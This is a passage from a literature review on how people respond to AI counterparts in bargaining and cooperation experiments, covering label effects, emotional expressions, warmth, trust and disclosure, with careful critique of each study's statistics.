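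The results conflict less when offers and acceptances are considered separately. A human beneficiary did not clearly make people's offers more generous in either experiment. In the three-player game, players labelled human offered "AI" opponents 0.93 points less than "human" ones under the first description and 0.68 points less under the second, but Godazgar and colleagues did not test whether the change between descriptions was more than chance. The improvement in Osaka was in decisions to accept or refuse an offer, which have no close equivalent in the three-player game. A player there who disliked a split could propose another or turn to the third player. In Osaka, refusing an offer directly reduced what the other side could earn, and people may have hesitated to do this to another participant.

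The experiments also differed in the information players had about who gained from the AI's earnings. In Osaka, people in the ordinary AI version knew that the AI's points would not affect anyone's pay. In the three-player game, the description of independent AI agents left out where their earnings went, so players could have assumed that somebody received them. The description of delegates implied that a person would gain but did not stress it. This contrast was therefore probably weaker than the one in Osaka, which would make a benefit harder to find.

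In the three-player game, calling the AI a delegate narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.7 pence, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a narrowing of 8.4 pence to a widening of 6.9 pence. This description could therefore have halved the gap. Godazgar and colleagues tested whether the effect was small enough to ignore and narrowly failed to show that it was (p = 0.051).

The Osaka result is based on few refusals. People turned down 18 of the AI's unfair offers when nobody would benefit from its points, and 3 when a person might. The main significance test treats these decisions as independent, although the 26 people in each version made about five decisions each. A few participants who refused repeatedly could have produced much of the difference.

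The Osaka experiment also had an unusual payment rule. Each participant's pay had a 50% chance of depending on their own points and a 50% chance of depending on the points an AI agent had won from someone else. The instructions did not spell out that points conceded to the AI could become another participant's money. The rule halved the personal cost of being generous and of refusing an unfair offer, which should have led to higher offers and more refusals. Average offers did not rise and refusals fell, so the lower cost can't explain the result. Some participants may have thought that the AI's points could come back to them, but Fu and colleagues report that most understood the rule.

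Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's strong bargaining position crowded out concern for the beneficiary and so kept offers from rising. This is possible, but the proposer in a one-shot ultimatum game is in an even stronger position. If Ozkes and colleagues' participants were willing to forgo money by making larger offers, a strong bargaining position does not explain why offers in Osaka stayed the same.

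A human beneficiary probably makes people less inclined to punish an AI for a stingy offer, but there is little sign that it makes them offer the AI more. Differences in study design could explain the remaining conflict between results. Repeating the three-player game and telling players plainly whether a person would receive the AI's earnings could test this. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to business, because the beneficiary in Osaka was a fellow participant. A retailer's AI purchasing agent earns money for a company, and a supplier may not feel bad about costing a company money.

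### When the label makes no difference

In some settings people seem to ignore whether a counterpart is labelled a human or an AI. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play a public goods game in groups of three people and one simple program, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and shared it equally among the four, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each player did better by keeping their tokens.

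People contributed 0.4 fewer tokens when the fourth player had the AI label, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues tested whether any effect was smaller than five tokens and found that it was, which is stronger evidence than an ordinary failure to find a difference. Five tokens is about 0.24 standard deviations, so an effect as large as the earnings gap in the three-player bargaining game, 0.44 standard deviations, would have shown up. The result did not depend on the 19% of participants who doubted what they had been told about their group.

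However, the interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats the 236 people as independent even though they played in groups and responded to each other's contributions. The equivalence test was also not part of the registered plan.

The more important limit is that players saw only the group's total contribution. They could not tell what the fourth player had done, and they could not give less to it without also giving less to the two other humans. Whether the fourth player, a program, contributed everything or nothing had no significant effect on what people contributed, so it is unsurprising that they did not react to its label either.

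Mutzner and colleagues offer this explanation, and also suggest that having a majority of humans in the group may protect against the machine penalty, the tendency to cooperate less with a partner identified as a machine. The bargaining results make the second idea less convincing, because the gap between players labelled human and AI was almost twice as large when most of the group had the human label (22.3 pence) as when most had the AI label (11.7 pence). Being able to single out the AI, which people can always do in a two-party negotiation, seems to matter more than how many humans are present.

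The 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues fits this account. Bots had an advantage in winning cooperation, but lost it once people knew they were bots. In a two-player game, people know exactly whose move they are answering. A penalty is still not inevitable when people can identify the machine, because fair behaviour by the machine can reduce it.

### From lower offers to the effect of warmth

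In these bargaining and cooperation experiments, the counterpart had almost no way to show warmth or dominance. Participants moved a marker on a grid, typed a number or chose how many tokens to contribute. Nobody could thank anyone, ask about their business or say that a price was final. So the experiments can't show whether a friendly or forceful message would have changed people's behaviour more if it came from a human than from an AI.

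The possible reasons people offer an AI less lead to different predictions about warmth and dominance. If people care less about an AI than about a person, its warmth may have little effect on them because they have less concern for it to appeal to. If they expect an AI to accept almost anything, one that pushes back could correct that expectation, and its dominance might win more from them than a person's would. Both could be true, in which case the difference between responses to an AI and to a person would not be the same for warmth as for dominance.

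A label effect also makes it harder to say what an equal response would be. Suppose friendly messages raised every opening offer in the three-player game by 20%. An offer of 3.33 points to a "human" would rise by 0.67, and an offer of 2.39 to an "AI" by 0.48. Warmth would then have a larger effect for the human in points but an equal effect for both in percentages. Researchers comparing responses to humans and AIs need to choose a measure beforehand, because when the starting offers differ, the effects can't be equal in both points and percentages unless they are zero.

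## The same emotional expression from a "human" and from a "computer"

People tend to offer less to a counterpart labelled AI before it has expressed anything. *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions* (de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, 2013) tested whether people also respond less to an AI's friendly or angry expressions. Participants saw animated faces that they thought were controlled by either a person or a program. Anger won larger concessions when participants thought it came from a person. The experiment was too small to show whether this belief also affected responses to friendlier expressions.

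### One face, two descriptions

The participants were mostly students at the University of Southern California, who played for points that raised their chance of winning $100. The researchers told some that another participant controlled the face on the screen, and others that they were facing a "computer agent". In fact, a program made every decision and chose every expression.

In one experiment, participants played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. Each player got 6 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0. The program's "cooperative" face smiled when both players had cooperated and showed regret when the program had defected and the participant had cooperated. The "competitive" face showed regret in the first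 case and smiled in the second. This is close to a test of warmth, although the faces differed only in when they showed each expression.

The other experiment reused the mobile phone negotiation in which students had conceded more to an angry buyer. The buyer's face either stayed neutral or showed anger after three of the participant's offers, and the buyer's offers followed the same script in every group. The researchers measured how far participants lowered their demands between the first round and the sixth, out of a possible 760 points.

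| Task and measure | Supposed sender | People | Average by expression | Signal effect | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, share of rounds in which people cooperated | Human | 45 | Cooperative 73%, competitive 55% | 18 percentage points | 0.026 |
| | Computer | 39 | Cooperative 64%, competitive 54% | 10 percentage points | 0.269 |
| Negotiation, reduction in points demanded | Human | 32 | Angry 286.7, neutral 101.5 | 185.2 points | 0.003 |
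| | Computer | 40 | Angry 166.8, neutral 157.3 | 9.5 points | 0.837 |

De Melo and colleagues concluded that expressions influence people more when they seem to come from a human, because each effect was statistically significant with the supposed human but not with the computer. But a significant result and a non-significant one don't establish that the two effects differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, the effect was 18 percentage points with the supposed human and 10 with the computer, and the uncertainty in each estimate was larger than that 8-point difference.

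The right test is of the interaction, which shows whether the difference between the human's and the computer's signal effects is larger than chance would produce. *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, another paper by the same researchers (De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch), reports this test on the prisoner's dilemma data and found no significant interaction (F(1, 80) = 0.49, p = 0.49). Calculated from the paper's figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference (human minus computer) runs from roughly −15 to +31 percentage points. The cooperative face could therefore have worked equally well for both senders, somewhat better for the computer, or far better for the human. The data do support an overall effect of cooperative expressions, which raised cooperation from 55% to 69% (p = 0.02).

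De Melo and colleagues also left out a third of the 126 people they recruited, because those people never saw both joy and regret. Whether someone saw both depended partly on their own choices, so excluding people on this basis could have biased the comparison. The researchers report the same pattern with everyone included, however.

They did not report a test of the interaction on concessions in the negotiation, but their means and standard deviations are enough to calculate one. The signal effects differ by about 176 points, which is significant (F(1, 68) ≈ 5.8, p ≈ 0.02). So the conclusion is better supported for anger than for cooperative expressions.

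The result is still fragile. The published figures imply that only 12 people faced the angry "human", and their concessions varied much more than those of any other group. A test that allows for this unequal variation gives p ≈ 0.04 and a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 343 points. Nearly a third of the 176 points comes from the neutral faces, because people conceded 56 points less to the neutral "human" than to the neutral computer, a gap that nobody predicted and that could easily be chance.

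There are two further problems with treating the 176 points as the effect of belief alone. Some participants probably doubted that they were facing a person. On scales such as "robot-like" to "human-like", people in the negotiation gave the supposed human an average of 3.84 out of 7, below the midpoint, and the computer 2.98. They may, however, have been rating the cartoonish face rather than whoever they thought controlled it. Doubts about facing a person would make the measured difference too small. On the other hand, the description changed more than whether the sender was a human or a computer. Participants could assume that another student also wanted the $100, and they had heard that players could control parts of their avatar's behaviour. They could therefore think that a student with money at stake had chosen to show an angry face.

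*Agent or Avatar?*, by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, also reports the two experiments and uses them to argue that animated characters can replace human actors in research on conflict. The three papers describe the same participants, so they are not independent replications.

### People also respond to a known computer

An earlier experiment suggests that a computer's anger affects people even when they know they are bargaining with a computer. In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011) told 150 participants that they would negotiate with computer agents, then used much the same phone sale. The agent's expression was angry, happy or neutral, and appeared either on its face or in typed sentences such as "I am starting to get really angry".

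On average, people lowered their demands by 151 points with the angry agent, 100 with the neutral one and 48 with the happy one. The difference between angry and happy was significant, but neither differed significantly from neutral (p = 0.159 and 0.157). The 103-point gap between anger and happiness is about as large as the 88-point gap in the original experiment by Van Kleef and colleagues, whose participants thought the buyer was a fellow student. This comparison is rough because the experiments and populations differ, but it doesn't suggest that people respond less to emotional expressions from a computer.

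The 2011 and 2013 results are compatible. In 2013, people conceded 9.5 points more to the angry computer than to the neutral one, with a 95% confidence interval from about −83 to +102, which easily includes the 51-point gain of 2011. The neutral computer of 2013 may also have done unusually well, since people conceded 157 points to it, compared with 91 to the neutral face in 2011. If that was luck, the 2013 experiment underestimated the effect of the computer's anger. Most plausibly, anger wins some concessions even when people know it comes from a computer, though probably fewer than anger from a person.

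The 2011 result has two weaknesses. First, the researchers excluded 24 people who reached a deal before the sixth round, and some groups lost more people than others. Each group began with 24 to 27 people, but only 16 remained in the happy-face group and 18 in the angry-text group. Settling early is itself a response to the counterpart, so excluding these people may have distorted the averages. Second, the researchers wrote in 2013 that their earlier participants might not have been sure what they were facing, because the character had a human name such as "Ethan". This is odd, because the 2011 paper says participants were explicitly told that the character was a computer, but it leaves some doubt about how firmly they believed that.

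The typed sentences are closer to what a chat-based AI agent would produce, and they worked at least as well as the face. Anger gained 69 points over neutral in text and 37 on the face, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Later games with supposed humans and computers

A larger experiment using a prisoner's dilemma did find a significant interaction. In *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing* (2018), De Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues recruited 281 people online and had each of them meet 18 counterparts. Half were supposedly human and half were computers, and each kind included cooperative, neutral and competitive faces. The software made the participant's choices in the first two rounds with each counterpart so that everyone saw the relevant expressions, and participants chose for themselves only in the third. Because each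 person met every combination, the researchers could compare each person's responses to different counterparts, which makes small differences easier to detect.

The effect of expressions depended on whether people thought they came from a human or a computer (p = 0.002). People cooperated more with "humans" than with computers when the faces were cooperative or neutral, but equally little with both when the faces were competitive. Changing from a competitive to a cooperative face therefore increased cooperation more when the sender was a "human".

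The "humans" already had an advantage with a neutral face, and de Melo and colleagues do not report whether a cooperative face increased it, so the results do not show that warmth works better when it comes from a "human". A cooperative face may have helped both senders equally, while a competitive one removed the "human" sender's advantage. In that case, the difference would lie in how people respond to signs of bad intentions.

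Other studies point towards similar responses to humans and machines, but don't test the difference directly. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019), people played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, they cooperated with emotionally expressive agents about as much as people do with each other, and more than with agents that gave no emotional cues. This suggests that expressions can offset the effect of the AI label. It doesn't show that expressions have the same effect from an AI as from a human, because they might have raised cooperation with a human too.

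*Emotional Expression in Simple Line Drawings of a Robot's Face* (2017) comes a little closer to this comparison. People offered more in an ultimatum game when a robot's drawn face changed expression than when it stayed still. The same was true when a person was supposedly responding through a similar face, and the final offers were almost equal. But the robot and the person appeared in separate studies, so differences between the participants could have hidden a real difference in how people respond to the two.

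### When people ignore the expression

Emotional expressions do not always change what people do in a negotiation. In *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation* (Antos, De Melo and colleagues, 2011), 88 people each played 12 negotiations with computer agents over how to divide a set of coins. Some agents always smiled, some always looked angry, some reacted to the offers they received, and others had a blank face or no face. The agents also used different bargaining strategies. For example, one kept nearly everything for itself, while another was more generous when the participant was.

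Across the 1,056 negotiations, the agent's strategy strongly affected how fast people conceded, but its anger did not. Smiling did not increase the joint gains, but it kept people negotiating with the selfish agent for about two rounds longer, perhaps because they took the smile as a sign that a better deal was possible.

The expressions more clearly affected whom people chose to deal with afterwards. After every three negotiations, participants picked one of the three agents as a partner for a game in which they could entrust it with some of their winnings. They chose smiling agents over angry ones by 25 percentage points when the agents returned generosity, but preferred angry ones by the same margin when the agents were selfish. Participants apparently found a selfish agent less trustworthy when it smiled than when its face matched its behaviour. The amount they entrusted did not depend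 on the expression.

Antos and colleagues suggest that people ignored the expressions while bargaining because the strategies were so predictable that a smile or a frown added no information. This is plausible but untested. The phone negotiations also used scripted offers, yet emotion affected concessions there. One difference is that each participant in the coin game met many agents, sometimes three in a row with the same strategy and different expressions, so they had a good chance to learn that expressions didn't predict what an agent would do. A supplier who deals with the same AI purchasing agent every month might learn this too.

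Credibility also seems to matter. *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (2020) found that expressions changed how much people cooperated when their counterpart's strategy was generous, but not when it was extortionate. The suggested reason is that people did not believe the extortionist's expressions were genuine. All of these results could occur even if people treated machines and humans alike, since a person whose smiles predicted nothing would probably lose influence too.

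### How an expression changes a decision

The leading explanation for these effects is that people use emotional expressions as information. Emotions follow from appraisals, which are judgements of how an event affects one's goals. People feel joy when an event helps their goals, and anger when it obstructs them and somebody else is to blame. An observer who sees both the event and the expression can therefore infer the goal. Gratch and de Melo (2019) call this "reverse appraisal" in *Inferring Intentions from Emotion Expressions in Social Decision Making*.

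Suppose the box supplier asks for 95 cents and the retailer's negotiator gets angry. The supplier infers that 95 cents is bad for the negotiator's goals and that the negotiator blames the supplier for it. It then infers that the negotiator wants a much lower price and may walk away, so it reduces its demand. Each step depends on the one before. If the supplier thinks the negotiator has no goals, or that a programmer set it to look angry after every offer, the supplier can't infer from the anger what price the negotiator would accept, and so has no reason to concede.

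Several experiments described by Gratch and de Melo support this account. A smile raised cooperation after mutual cooperation and lowered it after exploitation, so people were not simply responding to a pleasant face. A sentence stating the appraisal, such as "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it", had the same effect as a look of regret. This suggests that the findings may also apply to agents that communicate only in writing.

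Reverse appraisal could explain why a computer's anger won less in 2013, since people generally attribute less of a mind to computers than to humans. But a later experiment fits this explanation poorly. In *The Importance of Cognition and Affect for Artificially Intelligent Decision Makers* (de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, 2014), 186 students made offers to a computer agent in an ultimatum game. The students read that the agent either chose intentionally whether to accept or threw a die to decide. In each version, the agent's face either stayed neutral or showed joy at fair offers and sadness or anger at unfair ones.

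| How the agent decides | Neutral face | Emotional face | Gain from emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it intends | 36.5% | 42.1% | 5.6 points |
| By throwing a die | 27.1% | 31.5% | 4.4 points |

The percentages are the average shares that people offered. When a die decides, the agent's face can't reveal whether it will accept, so under reverse appraisal a selfish player has no reason to respond to it. Yet emotion raised offers nearly as much as when the agent decided for itself, and the interaction between emotion and who decided was far from significant (p = 0.81). This suggests that expressions also influence people in some other way, but it doesn't refute reverse appraisal, because the experiment could have missed a difference of several points in either direction.

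An expression may affect a person's decision by stirring an emotion in them or through what they infer from it. Choi, de Melo and colleagues (2014), in *Physiological evidence for a dual process model of the social effects*, measured skin conductance and heart rate while people played games with expressive computer characters. They concluded that expressions affected decisions in both ways, and that people who were physiologically more reactive relied more on their own feelings and less on inference. The emotional response may not require people to believe that the character has a mind. The threshold model makes a similar distinction between deliberate responses and reflexes.

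### Understanding a machine without caring about it

For warmth, responses to humans and AI may differ after people have inferred the agent's intentions. A person can understand that an AI intends to cooperate and still not mind exploiting it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, but cooperated less with cooperative AI than with cooperative humans. They cooperated less only when it served their own interests, and they felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI. *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) found that people felt less guilt about making unfair offers to a machine than to a person.

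If so, an AI should lose more of the benefit of warmth than of anger, because anger signals a likely refusal, which even a selfish negotiator has reason to heed. The experiments so far do not show this. The clearest loss was in the effect of anger, in the 2013 negotiation, while the prisoner's dilemma could not show a loss for cooperative expressions. People may have doubted that the computer's anger reflected its limits. Alternatively, the negotiation result may be exaggerated, as is common when a small experiment produces a large significant effect.

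### From animated faces to written negotiation

The 2013 and 2018 experiments that varied both the expression and the supposed sender used animated faces and programs with fixed rules. An agent built on a language model can explain why an offer is a problem, respond to the supplier's reasons and change its tone during the negotiation. These abilities could make its displeasure more informative than a preprogrammed frown, but they could also make its friendliness seem calculated if people think it can produce any tone on request.

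Anger is also a poor stand-in for dominance because it is cold as well as forceful. We can't tell from the 2013 negotiation whether the computer lost influence because people ignored its pressure or because its hostility didn't affect them. An agent that calmly states it may pay at most 92 cents expresses no emotion for people to disbelieve. People may even find this limit more credible from a program than from a person, since a company can prevent its software from exceeding it.

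## Whether an AI's warmth earns trust, cooperation and information

People are more satisfied with a friendly AI agent than a cold one, and they usually say they trust it a little more. The evidence is much weaker that they cooperate more with it or reveal more of the information a negotiator wants. Between people, warmth is thought to help by building trust, which makes the other side more cooperative and open, but any of these steps could fail with an AI.

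### Satisfaction without concessions

Prajod, Al Owayyed and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Virtual Agent Warmth on Human-Agent Negotiation*, tested warmth in a distributive negotiation by having 252 people haggle online with an animated salesman over a phone's price, warranty and service contract. The warm version smiled, gestured openly, wore blue, looked straight at the customer and asked questions during small talk beforehand. The cold version wore duller colours, kept its hands close to its body, often looked away and did most of the talking. Both versions made the same six offers in the same order, whatever the customer did.

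Customers of the warm salesman were more satisfied with the outcome than customers of the cold one (5.5 against 4.8 on a nine-point scale) and more willing to deal with it again (5.6 against 4.8). They did not clearly behave differently. The warm salesman closed 95 deals out of 126 and the cold one 86. Calculated from the paper's averages, a deal was worth about 352 of the 570 available points to the warm salesman and 349 to the cold one. The researchers had expected the warm salesman to get worse terms, as friendly human buyers did when they bargained over a sugar bowl.

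The experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect on the number of deals. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in agreement rates runs from 4 percentage points fewer with the warm salesman to 18 more. Customers also had little reason to repay friendliness, because the highest scorer won a $50 bonus. (The paper's text adds that customers would recommend the warm salesman more, while its table gives the higher score to the cold one, probably because the columns are swapped.)

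In a pilot study, 16 friends, relatives and fellow students of the researchers rated the warm salesman as clearly friendlier (7.8 against 6.4) but about equally trustworthy (6.8 against 6.6). The sample is too small to prove much, but the result suggests that liking may not be a good measure of trust.

Chatbots built on language models seem to gain some trust from warmth. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people talk to a chatbot about subjects such as biology or relationships, and varied its instructions to give it three levels of warmth and three of competence. Trust rose by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale from the lowest to the highest level of warmth, and by 2.3 points from the lowest to the highest level of competence. Almost all of the gain from warmth came between the lowest and middle levels,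 and the highest level added nothing measurable. The comparison between warmth and competence depends on how incompetent the worst version was, but it suggests that warmth won't make up for mistakes such as a purchasing agent getting delivery dates wrong.

Another 57 people used a chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy, or recognizing what someone thinks or feels, raised trust by about half a point. Affective empathy, or sharing the feeling, made the chatbot seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust. The experiment would probably have detected an effect on trust as small as a third of a point. If this carries over to negotiation, an agent would gain more by noting that late payment would leave the supplier short of cash than by saying it was sorry about that.

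Warmth can also arouse suspicion when it comes with too much agreement. In Sun and Wang (2026), *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, 224 people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot that either praised them or kept a neutral tone, and either shifted towards their opinion or kept presenting both sides. When it praised people, they found it less authentic if it agreed with them (3.55 on a seven-point scale) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). When its tone was neutral, they found it more authentic if it agreed (4.09 against 3.71). People who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more.

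The evidence for this reversal is modest (p = 0.033), and praise also made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, which was associated with higher trust. Still, a retailer's agent may do better to concede a cent in a businesslike tone than with compliments. However, the chatbot gives up nothing by agreeing about driverless cars, while conceding a cent a box costs the retailer money.

None of these experiments included a counterpart that people believed was human. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of an AI's warmth, but can't show whether the same warmth from a person would have had a larger effect.

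### The same kind words under an AI label

Experiments on written emotional support can partly fill this gap, because researchers can keep the words fixed and change only the supposed author. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin and colleagues found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they thought a message came from an AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, these effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so people felt equally heard by humans and the AI.

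Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people, who described emotional situations and received replies. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some of them to humans. People rated the replies attributed to humans as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Participants who suspected that an AI had helped write these replies rated them lower.

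The label mattered mostly for replies that stressed sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This bears directly on the difference in signal effects, because that quantity can be worked out in either direction:

[Y(human, warm) − Y(human, cold)] − [Y(AI, warm) − Y(AI, cold)] = [Y(human, warm) − Y(AI, warm)] − [Y(human, cold) − Y(AI, cold)]

The right-hand side is the label effect for warm messages minus the label effect for cold ones. If the AI label lowers ratings more when a message is warm, then warmth raises ratings less when the message is labelled as coming from an AI. Rubin and colleagues compared caring replies with more detached but still supportive ones, so "cold" overstates their baseline. Their study is still the best evidence that people discount emotional warmth from an AI, at least in their ratings. It also fits Kadambi and colleagues' finding that a chatbot gained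 trust by understanding people but not by sharing their feelings.

Another experiment found a smaller discount. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports an experiment in which 641 people read advice to a friend facing a break-up. Humans wrote half of the texts, and the language model GPT-4 wrote the other half. The researchers told some readers that every text came from a human and others that every text came from an AI. They didn't tell the rest who wrote the texts. Readers found GPT-4's texts more understanding and more caring, so they can serve as the warm version. The ratings are on a five-point scale.

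| What readers rated | Label | Human-written text | AI-written text | Advantage of AI-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Human | 3.64 | 4.13 | 0.49 |
| | AI | 3.52 | 3.91 | 0.39 |
| Understanding of the friend's feelings | Human | 3.58 | 4.18 | 0.60 |
| | AI | 3.54 | 3.98 | 0.44 |
| Motivation to engage with the friend | Human | 3.96 | 4.32 | 0.36 |
| | AI | 3.86 | 4.13 | 0.27 |

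The better texts lost only between a fifth and just over a quarter of their advantage under the AI label. Even that loss is uncertain, because the strongest evidence for it, in ratings of understanding (p = 0.034), missed the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set. Festor and colleagues concluded that wording matters more than beliefs about authorship, and their results support this for readers of someone else's advice. Inattention to the label probably doesn't explain the small effect, because the researchers excluded nearly 300 people who could not correctly recall their instructions.

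The two results may differ because Rubin's participants were reading replies to their own troubles. Whether the writer cares matters more to people when a kind message is addressed to them than when it is addressed to a stranger. A supplier is also addressed directly when a customer's AI agent asks how business is going, so Rubin's result, in which people discounted the AI's warmth more, is probably the better guide.

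People may rate AI messages lower partly because of the AI label itself, however warm the message is. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as more empathic (by 0.27 standard deviations) and more reliable (by 0.28) when they thought a human rather than an AI had written it. If the label somewhat lowers ratings of everything about a message, it could lower them equally for warm and curt messages, and warmth would then have the same effect from an AI as from a human.

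### Low expectations

People have these doubts before an AI has written anything. In the imagined job negotiations mentioned earlier, from Sondern, Arnhold and Hertel's *Employment Negotiations With an Algorithm?* (2025), people expected less of an AI than of a human, even when the AI had an avatar. The gap was smaller among people who were skilled with digital technology and positive about it, so it may shrink as more people use such agents at work.

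Low expectations could work in an AI's favour. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that when people received support after a minor slight, such as a rude remark, they thought the AI exceeded their expectations of empathy by more than human supporters did. This made its support seem more effective. If suppliers expect only a price from an AI purchasing agent, its question about their paper costs might make more of an impression than the same question from a human manager, whose small talk is routine.

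This argument predicts that warmth will have a larger effect from an AI than from a human, while the findings of Rubin and colleagues suggest a smaller one. Both can be true for a while. The pleasant surprise of a warm AI wears off once people learn to expect it, as it would for a supplier renewing a contract with the same agent for the third time, but the belief that a machine can't care may persist.

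People who rate an AI's kindness highly may still prefer to get it from a human. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people imagined painful situations, such as the death of a parent, and drew a reply from one of two decks, truthfully marked "HUMAN" and "AI". Across four studies, they chose the human deck more often but rated the AI's replies higher when they did choose them. The AI's ratings came only from people who had just chosen it, so they probably overstate how highly others would have rated the replies. The preference for humans resembles that of the bargainers who gave up money to avoid an AI.

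### Warm words and generous moves

So far, warmth has meant a friendly manner. In experiments on cooperation, however, a "kind" or "cooperative" machine is usually one that makes generous moves. Such moves give something up, while warm words can go with any offer. The retailer's agent could thank the supplier at length and offer 88 cents a box, or offer 95 cents without a greeting.

People who know they are playing with a machine often don't return its generosity, as in the 2021 experiments by Karpus and colleagues on the exploitation of cooperative AI. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerized players, which concluded that people become more selfish when some of the other players are artificial, and try to exploit those players. Yasseri and colleagues describe this as an unequal obligation, in which people count on a machine to cooperate but feel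 less bound to cooperate in return.

Karpus and others later compared countries in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* and found that people exploited cooperative machines in only some of them. Estimates from one country are therefore a poor guide to how suppliers elsewhere will treat a generous agent.

Most of those machines could not talk. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with agents that could, so what they said can be compared with what they did. The 1,152 participants played a prisoner's dilemma ten times, each time with a new partner, and exchanged two rounds of messages before every choice. In the main part of the experiment, they knew whether their partners were humans or machines. Each participant met either only other people or only agents of one type: "cooperative"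 agents that tried to help, "selfish" agents that pursued only their own score, or "fair" agents that balanced the common good against their own interest and slightly favoured the latter.

All three types talked people into agreements to cooperate, and they differed in whether they kept them.

| Agent | Agent's conduct after promising to cooperate | People's cooperation compared with human pairs |
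|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Kept its promises | About half a standard deviation lower |
| Fair | Broke them occasionally | No significant difference |
| Selfish | Broke them often | About one standard deviation lower |

People found the selfish agents' messages roughly as good as those of humans and frequently struck agreements with them, but cooperated with them least. This is a fairly clear sign that an AI's warm words won't earn cooperation for long if its actions don't match them, even when each partner is new, because people learn how agents of its kind tend to act.

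The cooperative agents made the most generous moves and wrote the warmest messages, which participants found more courteous than those of the fair agents. Participants also rated the cooperative agents more trustworthy, likable and fair than human partners, yet cooperated with them less than with humans. They therefore did not hold back because they doubted that the agents would keep their word. Some participants seem to have exploited these agents because they trusted them completely.

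Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms explain why the fair agents did better. Partners changed every round, so fear of punishment by the same partner can't explain it. When the researchers paid participants for correctly guessing how often others cooperated, people who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, above even those in human pairs. People who had played with cooperative agents split into those who expected others to return the kindness and those who expected others to take advantage of it.

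In the study's statistical models, people cooperated more with human partners they found trustworthy, whereas perceived intelligence and fairness predicted cooperation with agents. The surveys were taken after the game, so people may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had done. But these correlations are consistent with the main result that making an agent more likable did not make people treat it better.

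Wang and colleagues describe fair agents as overcoming the machine penalty, which is about right for the overall rate of cooperation. The difference from human pairs was small (0.11 standard deviations), although an experiment of this size could have missed a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. However, a penalty remained in that people broke promises to fair agents more often than promises to humans. Fair agents also reached more agreements than human partners did, which probably offset the broken promises.

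The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of warm words, because an agent's persona changed both its messages and its moves. It can't show what a cooperative agent would have achieved with curt messages, or a fair one with effusive ones. A full test would vary messages and moves independently and include partners labelled as human. The evidence so far suggests that an AI negotiator gains more from conceding when the other side concedes than from always conceding, and that politeness doesn't protect an agent that always gives way.

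### Personal secrets and bargaining secrets

In an integrative negotiation, warmth should help most by getting people to share information, and machines have a reputation for getting people to open up. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Lucas and colleagues (2014) with a virtual interviewer. Yang and Nyarko (2026) report in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that people in this experiment were more willing to disclose when they believed the interviewer was an AI rather than a human. They also cite Merwin and colleagues (2025), who found that people disclosed about equally to both. This second finding is closer to the pooled result of the earlier meta-analysis, in which self-disclosure to humans and to agents hardly differed.

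People may open up to machines because they are less afraid of being judged. In three of their studies, Raveendhran and Foulk found that employed Americans worried less about making a bad impression when they received support from an AI rather than a human, and felt better as a result. This held whether participants imagined the conversation or actually had it.

An AI label can also make people less forthcoming. Kleinert and colleagues found that students gave shorter answers to personal questions when they thought their partner was an AI, which suggests they were less motivated to take part. Once people do talk, the benefits may be similar. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people gained emotional and relational benefits from a 25-minute conversation about feelings, whether they believed their partner was an AI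 or a person.

All of this concerns personal disclosure, where the main risk is shame. In a negotiation, disclosure is risky because the listener might profit from it. If the supplier admits that it could accept 89 cents, or that it badly needs cash by the end of the month, the retailer can use that to push the price down. Negotiating with an AI that can't judge the supplier doesn't remove this risk, because the company behind the AI may still profit.

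A procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang (2020), summarized by Yang and Nyarko, shows how much this second risk matters. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer would value most. Recommending it before the auction could increase competition and lower the price, while recommending it afterwards cost the winner nothing. Only 42% of bidders asked before the auction recommended the location, compared with 94% of winners asked afterwards.

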